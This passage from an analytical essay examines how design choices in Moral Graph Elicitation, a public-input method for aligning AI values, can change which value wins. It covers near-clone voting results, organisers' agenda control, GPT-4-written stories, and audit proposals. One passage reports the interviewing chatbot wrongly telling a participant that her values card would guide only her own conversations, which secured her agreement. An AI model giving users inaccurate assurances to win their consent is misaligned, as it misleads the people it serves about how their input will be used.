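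The pair's combined weight has risen from 50% to 52%, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that some change of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose one card stands alone and three others lie close together. If the three are equally far apart, then by symmetry they should split the group's half equally, with 1/6 each. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should count almost as one card, so the weights should be 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. Both arrangements are possible however small the group is, so a method that always kept the group's total fixed would have to give very different weights to almost identical cards. Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method avoids this by letting the total change a little.

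Berriaud and Wattenhofer let the user choose the distance used to compute these weights. Distance between embeddings, the obvious candidate for values cards, could reduce a card's weight because of a card that contradicts it, while leaving a true duplicate in different words at full weight. Blair and colleagues found that common embedding models often place an opinion further from a rewording of it than from its opposite.

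The radius is also hard to choose because embeddings have many dimensions, often 1,536. In 1,536 dimensions, two balls whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart overlap by only about 5%, so the method would treat the two cards as almost unrelated. The radius would therefore have to be far larger than the distance at which cards should start to share weight.

Even with a good distance measure, the method partly treats different values as duplicates. "Epistemic Humility" and "Honest Exchange" are different values, but they would probably lie close together and share some of their weight. This is a reasonable compromise when people can't confidently say whether two cards express the same value, but it underweights cards that are clearly distinct.

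### Near-clones in real votes

Berriaud and Wattenhofer call independence of clones and similar exact properties "very brittle", since they give no guarantee once two options differ at all. Delemazure studied how much this brittleness matters for voting rules, using two measures of how close a pair of candidates is to being clones. The first is the share of voters who don't rank the two next to each other. The second is the average number of places, across voters, that one candidate would have to move to be next to the other.

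The measures can disagree. Suppose ten voters rank 100 candidates. Five begin with a₂, a₁, a₃ and four begin with a₁, a₂, a₃. The last voter puts a₁ first, a₃ second and a₂ last. Only this voter separates a₁ from a₂, so the first measure is 0.1, but bringing them together takes 98 moves, an average of 9.8 per voter. Four voters separate a₁ from a₃, each by one candidate, so both measures are 0.4. So a₁ is closer to a₂ by the first measure but closer to a₃ by the second.

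Tideman's criterion cannot be extended to near-clones, even with three candidates, if the rule follows the majority when two candidates remain. Suppose 100 voters rank a, b, c, another 100 rank c, b, a, and one ranks a, c, b. Then b and c are perfect clones, and a and b are near-clones because only one voter in 201 separates them. If a wins, b should win when a withdraws, but c beats b by 101 to 100. If b or c wins, the other should win when the winner withdraws, but a beats each of them by 101 to 100.

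Delemazure also tried a weaker requirement, that for at least one of the two near-clones, removing it doesn't change whether the pair wins or whether any outsider wins. With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule all fail even this requirement, however few voters separate the pair.

One example shows how Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule fail. Suppose there are 1,300 voters, and all but 13 of them rank a and b next to each other. These are the head-to-head results:

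| Winner | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | 1,280 |
| b | c | 12 |
| c | a | 8 |
| a | d | 4 |
| d | b | 2 |

Candidates c and d tie. Ranked Pairs accepts a over b and b over c, so it has to reject c over a, and a wins. If b withdraws, Ranked Pairs accepts c over a, and c wins. If a withdraws, d beats b and b beats c, so d wins. A near-clone therefore wins only if both near-clones run. Schulze's rule gives the same three results.

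The example needs an election that is nearly tied. Changing 13 ballots can shift a margin by at most 26, which is enough to reverse every result in the table except a's victory over b. If the other margins were in the hundreds, 13 unusual ballots would make no difference. This is reassuring for large elections but less so for a moral graph, where an edge based on 15 judgements cannot have a margin above 15.

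With three candidates and no tie for first place, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule always satisfy the weaker requirement, and instant-runoff voting satisfies it if at most a third of the voters separate the pair. Delemazure extends the result for Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule to elections with more candidates and an odd number of voters, if a group of at most three candidates beats everyone else head to head. Most large elections seem to meet this condition.

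Delemazure then examined three collections of real rankings. None of 1,070 Scottish local elections had a pair of perfect clones, although parties often put up several candidates. On average, 24% of voters separated the closest pair. Of the pairs that at most 20% of voters separated, 99.4% came from the same party. In figure skating, 22 of 48 competitions had perfect clones, largely because there were only seven to nine judges and they tended to agree.

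The third collection is the most relevant to a moral graph. It comes from 2,581 mini-juries of five people, who each ranked four statements that a language model had written from the participants' opinions. Perfect clones appeared in 36.5% of these groups, compared with 17.3% for random rankings of the same size.

For every pair of near-clones, defined as a pair that some voters but no more than 20% separate, Delemazure checked whether either candidate could withdraw without affecting the result. These are the shares of pairs that passed:

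| Rule | Scottish elections | Mini-juries | Figure skating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 94% | 85% | 100% |
| Ranked Pairs | 94% | 83% | 100% |
| Borda | 84% | 71% | 100% |
| Plurality | 84% | 73% | 100% |

Rules that are independent of perfect clones also handle near-clones better than other rules do, although no theorem guarantees it. The skating competitions are a weak test of the rules, because most had a clear winner. In the mini-juries, where a near-clone is a pair that exactly one of the five people separates, even Ranked Pairs failed for about one such pair in six. Values cards resemble the mini-jury statements, since a language model writes both and only a few people judge each pair. Near-duplicates would therefore probably change the winner fairly often in a moral graph that used Ranked Pairs.

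The advantage of Ranked Pairs extends beyond clones. In 98% of the Scottish elections, no losing candidate could have changed the Ranked Pairs winner by withdrawing. The figure was 93% for instant-runoff voting, 84% for Borda and 68% for plurality.

The weaker requirement was much less informative. In the mini-juries, instant-runoff voting violated it for 5% of the pairs that two of the five people separated, but only 3% of the pairs that all five separated. When two statements are far apart on every ballot, one of them is usually a clear loser, and removing it changes nothing. Delemazure concludes that the requirement may be too weak to mean much in practice.

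No one yet knows whether any sensible rule can cope with near-clones when there are four or more candidates. Delemazure suggests considering rules that choose the winner by lottery, and requiring only that a near-clone's withdrawal change each candidate's chances by no more than a small amount. A developer could get a similar effect without a lottery by training a model on several leading values in proportion to their scores. If the scores changed gradually, a near-duplicate would then shift the mixture slightly instead of replacing one value with another.

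## Who controls which values are merged and which are seen

Every ranking rule starts from a set of cards and a set of judgements. Before the rule is applied, somebody has already decided which cards count as one value and which pairs people compare. These decisions can change the winner even if every participant answers sincerely and the rule is good.

*Agenda power* is the ability to influence an outcome by choosing which options and comparisons people see, without changing anyone's judgement. Suppose most voters prefer *a* to *b*, most prefer *b* to *c*, and most prefer *c* to *a*. A chair who holds a vote between two candidates and then puts the winner against the third can make any candidate win by bringing them in last. If *a* faces *b* first, *a* wins and then loses to *c*. If *b* faces *c* first, *b* wins and then loses to *a*.

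### Control, cloning and candidacy

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick studied this power in 1992 and called it *control*. In their model, a chair knows how everyone will vote and cannot change any vote, but can add or remove candidates or voters, or split either group into preliminary rounds. They asked when the chair can make a favourite win. In *Anyone but Him* (2005), Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe also asked when the chair can stop a particular candidate from winning. The answers to these two questions often differ.

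Suppose a candidate wins only by beating every other candidate head to head. Adding a candidate can stop the current winner from winning if the newcomer beats them, but it can't make a loser win, because the loser's earlier defeat still stands. Removing other candidates can make a loser win but can't stop a winner.

The same is true of unbeaten values in a moral graph without cycles. A new card can supersede an unbeaten value, but it cannot make a value unbeaten once participants have judged it less wise than another. Someone who wants a particular value to remain unbeaten therefore benefits if wiser values never enter the graph.

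Under plurality, working out which candidates to add or remove is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast in large elections. This difficulty offers little protection against manipulation in a small graph. Twenty doubtful pairs of cards, each of which can be merged or kept apart, give about a million combinations. If a computer takes a millisecond to rank the values for each combination, it can try them all in under 18 minutes.

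*Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) considers a campaign manager who can replace any candidate with several versions. Each voter ranks the versions next to each other, in any order. Under plurality, the manager has some chance of making a losing candidate win or tie if at least one voter ranks that candidate first. For example, if the manager's candidate has 10 votes and two rivals have 60 and 30, replacing the first rival with six versions and the second with three could leave everyone with 10.

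The manager doesn't control how voters order the versions, but if voters order them at random, the manager can make success under plurality arbitrarily close to certain by adding more versions. Minimax, which scores each candidate by its worst defeat, is much harder to exploit, because the versions of a rival have to beat each other in a cycle by nearly unanimous votes. Elkind and colleagues found such a cycle once in a million random trials with five voters and twenty versions.

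They point out that a clone's effect is easier to predict than a new candidate's, because the manager already knows where voters will rank the clone. Recruiting a politician who closely resembles another is difficult, but a language model can reword a values card in seconds.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, let candidates decide for themselves whether to stand. Let V(C) be the winner when everyone in C stands. A rule is *candidate stable* if no losing candidate can change the winner by staying out:

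V(C) = V(C \ {a}) for every a in C other than V(C).

With three or more potential candidates, any rule that meets this condition and always elects a unanimous favourite is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's top choice wins every time.

Dutta and colleagues' 1998 draft gives an example with the same cycle of majorities. The voters first choose between a and b, and the winner then faces c. Voters who think ahead realise that a would lose to c while b would beat c, so the first vote is in effect a choice between c and b, and b wins. If c withdraws, a beats b. Candidate c can't win either way, but will withdraw if c prefers a to b.

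Clones are easier to deal with than other losing candidates. Berker and colleagues show that if candidates' preferences about who wins follow the clone structure, a clone-independent rule gives none of them a reason to drop out. But Dutta and colleagues' theorem implies that no reasonable voting rule can keep every other losing candidate from affecting the result. The theorem assumes full rankings, so it doesn't strictly apply to a moral graph, though removing the middle value of a chain can similarly change the result there.

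### Choosing a winner by choosing mergers

Suppose a moral context has three leading values, A, X and Y, each of which supersedes three other cards. PageRank gives each leader a score of 3.55b, where b is the base score. Two of the three cards under each leader are so alike that a careful reader could count them as either one value or two. Merging such a pair lowers its leader's score to 2.7b.

| Pairs merged | A | X | Y | Winner |
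|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55b | 3.55b | 3.55b | Three-way tie |
| Under X and Y | 3.55b | 2.7b | 2.7b | A |
| Under A and Y | 2.7b | 3.55b | 2.7b | X |
| Under A and X | 2.7b | 2.7b | 3.55b | Y |
| All three | 2.7b | 2.7b | 2.7b | Three-way tie |

An organiser who knows the judgements can make any of the three win and can defend each merger on its own. A critic would notice the bias only by comparing the decisions and seeing that two doubtful pairs were each merged into one card while a third, equally doubtful pair was kept separate.

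A single cut-off for all pairs limits this freedom. Suppose the similarity of the two cards is 0.95 under A, 0.92 under X and 0.88 under Y. A cut-off of 0.90 merges the pairs under A and X, so Y wins. A cut-off of 0.85 merges all three pairs and produces a tie. No cut-off makes A or X the only winner, but an organiser who prefers Y can still choose 0.90 over 0.85.

The order of events in the 2023 run gave better protection. The system matched each card during the interview, before anyone had judged it, so nobody could know which leader a merger would hurt. The chair in the 1992 model, by contrast, knows every vote in advance. An organiser could regain some of that knowledge by running pilots with several settings and keeping the setting whose result they liked best. The Meaning Alignment Institute's original plan to keep deduplicating in the background would also have allowed mergers after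 voting had begun.

Basing the starting weights on the number of people would remove this power, because A, X and Y would then each keep the same score across all eight ways of treating the three pairs.

### Comparisons that nobody offers

No ranking rule can make up for a missing comparison. Two populations might agree about everything except whether W is wiser than A. Nearly everyone in the first thinks it is, and hardly anyone in the second does. If nobody in either population reads a story about moving from A to W, both give the same answers, so any rule must rank the values identically, even though A should be superseded only in the first population.

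Independence of clones and composition consistency don't limit control over which values are merged and which are seen, since they only restrict what a rule does with the answers it receives. A rule also can't rank a value that never became a card.

Nearly all comparisons in the 2023 graph are missing. In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute had enough votes to consider 71 potential edges, about 2% of the 3,570 possible pairs. The paper's later count of 100 may be higher partly because it ties every edge to a moral context, so a pair judged in two contexts could count twice.

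Many of the missing comparisons would have been pointless, such as one between a value about homework and a value about describing weapons. But if the 85 values were divided evenly among the three opening questions, about 1,160 pairs would still share a question. Collecting fifteen judgements on each pair would take 17,400 answers, or 5,800 people reading three stories each. The study had only 500 participants, so somebody had to choose which of these pairs to leave out.

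### Who made the choices in 2023

These are the main decisions that shaped the graph before any ranking took place:

| Decision | Who or what made it | What a participant could do |
|---|---|---|
| The three opening questions | The organisers | Pick one |
| What the card says | GPT-4, following the organisers' prompts | Ask for changes |
| Whether the card matches an older one | An embedding search and a prompted model | Say how well the older card fits |
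| The moral contexts | A language model | See the context when judging a story |
| Which six cards to show for a separate vote | A formula using votes, age and similarity | Vote for any of the six |
| Which values can be compared | A prompted model that sorts them into groups | Nothing |
| The story for each pair | GPT-4 | Agree or disagree that the person became wiser |
| Who reads which story | Similarity to the participant's own value | Nothing |
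| How many votes and how much agreement an edge needs | The organisers | Nothing |

Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately chose divisive opening questions. The wording of these questions also steers people towards some values. In one, a parent asks, "How can I make him behave properly?", which invites answers about discipline. A parent who asked why their son had lost interest in school would probably have drawn different answers.

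The chatbot interviewer also has power, as the conversation behind the "Religious Adherence" card shows. When the participant objected that she could not encourage people in other religions, the chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. She still said no, and accepted the card only after the chatbot asked about her own conversations with ChatGPT. But the chatbot's assurance was wrong, because the institute wanted one model for people of every political and cultural group. Some participants may therefore have agreed to a different use of their cards from the one the organisers planned.

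How the model divides contexts can decide which value wins, much as preliminary rounds can. In the seven-value example, A wins when there is a single context. Suppose the model instead splits it into "when the child is upset" and "when the child is bored", with the edges from B and C to A in the first context and the other three edges in the second. A wins the first context, but X beats A in the second, 2.7b to 1.85b. Participants saw the context when they judged a story, so they could notice a badly drawn one, but they couldn't change it.

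Sorting values into groups excludes the most comparisons. If GPT-4 sorted 85 values into 17 groups of five, only 170 pairs could be compared, less than 5% of the total. If A and X fell into different groups, nobody would compare them, however many people took part.

GPT-4 also sets the direction of each story. Suppose participants have no settled view on two values and would split evenly between them, but a persuasive story raises agreement with its direction to 60%. Among fifteen readers, the chance of a majority for that direction rises from 50% to 79%. If GPT-4 had written the story in the opposite direction, the opposite edge would have had the same 79% chance. The story's direction would therefore determine many edges on which people have no firm opinion, though the institute's other filters would remove some of them.

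Assigning stories to participants whose values resemble those in the story determines who votes on each edge. Suppose 40% of all participants would agree that moving from B to A is a gain in wisdom, but 70% of those whose own values resemble A or B would agree. If fifteen people chosen at random read the story, a majority agrees 21% of the time. If all fifteen have values resembling A or B, a majority agrees 95% of the time. There is a good case for asking people who know the values from experience, but an edge in the graph then represents agreement among those people rather than the public.

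For the separate vote on which values were wise to apply, the system took the 12 "hottest" cards, meaning those with the most votes per showing, and the 12 newest. It ranked them by similarity to the participant's own value and displayed the top six. A card can drop out of this selection by chance. If half of all participants would choose a certain card, there is still a 31% chance that at most one of the first four people shown it will do so. Its score would then be 25% or less, while participants chose displayed cards about 38% of the time overall. Once newer cards replace it on the newest list, it may not be shown again, and its score could not improve.

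PageRank used only the edges, so losing votes on this screen did not directly lower a card's rank. Losing votes would matter more under the institute's August 2023 plan to combine them with the wisdom judgements. The votes would also be a poor measure of popularity to add to the ranking.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the institute steered the result towards a value it favoured. GPT-4 or a formula made many of the decisions, and no individual could easily have predicted their combined effect. But GPT-4 has its own tendencies, such as, perhaps, rating personal growth as wiser than obedience. A tendency like that could influence the card, the grouping and the story, and the errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

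### Published data and audit trails

The Meaning Alignment Institute relies on openness to address worries about manipulation. It released a visual explorer of the graph, data on participants and their contributions, and its code. It argues that a graph people can read makes it harder for an AI company to interfere in secret, for instance by overemphasising a value that suits its business. It also proposes that an outside group could check how conversations became values, and that the whole process could have an audit trail.

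A moral graph is more transparent than what most developers offer, because anyone can trace a winning value back to the people who articulated it and the judgements that put it on top.

However, a trace that starts from a winner won't lead to a card the deduplicator absorbed or a story GPT-4 never wrote. An auditor would also need each participant's original card, the neighbours the search returned, the model's decision on each, the groups of values and the stories each participant saw. With these records, an outsider could detect the pattern of mergers that favoured Y, even though each merger looked reasonable.

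To reduce the bias that GPT-4's stories may introduce, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing them with real accounts of people changing their values, taken from users' conversations. Participants might also find these accounts more credible. But somebody would still have to choose which accounts to show, and people who have moved from one value to another are not a random sample of those who considered doing so.

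They claim robustness only for well-meaning participants. As evidence, they report that participants felt their values expressed what they cared about, regardless of how ideological their first message was. This is some evidence about the interview, but it doesn't test what an organiser could do by changing the matching prompt or the groups.

### Other ways of asking the public

Other developers who consult the public have made these choices differently. In Collective Constitutional AI, where researchers merged similar statements by hand, the organisers supplied the first statements. Members of the public then added their own and voted on one another's, subject to moderation. Early statements have an advantage because more people can vote on them, and they show newcomers what kind of statement to write.

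Klingefjord and colleagues had to make the same choice when they ran two comparison studies on pol.is. For one, they reused 25 of the earlier project's opening statements. For the other, they used the first 25 responses from their own interviews about abortion. A moral graph avoids this problem because its pool of cards starts empty. The organisers contribute no values of their own, but they still have influence through the opening questions and the interview.

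OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the intended behaviour of its models, and found broad agreement. It changed the document in response to some of the disagreements, but kept the final decision on which changes to make.

OpenAI's own Model Spec also shaped the questions. In January 2026, OpenAI explained on its alignment blog that the prompts came from scenarios covering principles in the Model Spec that people could plausibly see as subjective. This is a sensible way to find out whether the public agrees with those principles, but it is less likely to reveal concerns that the Model Spec doesn't mention.

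In the same work, participants rated criteria for a good answer from 0 to 10, with a plus sign for "do this" and a minus sign for "avoid this". They could also write in their own criteria, but other participants never saw these, so each was rated only by the person who wrote it. If someone added a criterion that 80% of participants would have rated above everything on the list, the data would contain one high rating for it, just as it would for a criterion nobody else cared about.

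Moral Graph Elicitation does much better here, because a participant's value can appear in stories that other people judge. This is the main way a rare but wise value could win. The selection of stories therefore matters a lot, because a card that appears in no story is in the same position as a criterion that only its author has rated.

These design choices are likely to affect more people in future. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

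### An outside audit

An outside group could measure how much the organisers' choices affected a moral graph. The easiest test is to repeat the matching with different cut-offs and arrival orders. About 485 people reached a card in 2023, which gives 117,370 possible pairs of original cards. The group could have a model assess each pair once, store the results, and then simulate any number of arrival orders without running the model again.

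They might try five cut-offs with 200 random orders each, and compute the winner in every context for each of the 1,000 resulting graphs. If the winner changed in 10% of them, the margin of error from sampling the orders would be about two percentage points. The results should include the alternative winners, because a change between two similar values matters less than a change between opposites.

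In the example with three leaders and three doubtful pairs, an auditor can list all eight possibilities. A, X and Y each win outright in one of them, and the other five end in a tie. Anyone who saw these results would know that the judgements don't favour any of the three, even if the published graph had a clear winner.

Auditors can use the existing answers to test extra mergers more fully than extra splits. If a new version of the graph merges two canonical cards, they can pool the answers about both. If it splits one card into two, all the answers are about the wording participants saw, and the other card has none. Testing a stricter standard for treating values as the same would therefore require new participants.

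The auditors could also count how few answers would have to change for another value to win. Suppose fifteen people judged each of the five edges in the seven-value example, and the edges from C and D to A each had a majority of 8 to 7. Changing two of the 75 answers, one on each of these edges, would remove both edges and make X the winner. If every majority had been 12 to 3, removing the same two edges would take ten changed answers. If the auditors published this number next to each winner, developers could see which values they can rely on.

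Missing comparisons are harder to audit. The auditors could pick pairs at random from those without an edge, write stories about them and recruit fifteen people to judge each pair. If they tested 30 pairs and found no new edge, up to about 10% of the remaining pairs could still deserve one, at the usual 95% confidence level. If about 1,060 pairs that share an opening question have no edge, roughly 100 edges could be missing, as many as the graph contains. Testing 100 pairs without finding an edge would lower that limit to about 30, but it would require 1,500 answers, as many as the original run could have collected.

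The auditors could also test the stories on new participants. Half could read about someone moving from B to A, and half about the reverse. If a majority of each group thinks the person became wiser, the edge depends on the storytelling and should be removed. The auditors could also give some stories to people chosen at random and compare their answers with those of people whose own values are similar to those in the story. Using a different model to group the values and write the stories would show how much of the graph came from GPT-4's tendencies.

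In future runs, the organisers could publish their prompts, cut-offs and choice of models before anyone takes part, which would stop them from trying several settings and keeping their favourite. They could also let people who haven't seen the votes decide doubtful mergers. Neither step would reveal values that the opening questions didn't bring out. To find those, the organisers would have to interview new participants with differently worded questions about the same situations and see whether the same values won.
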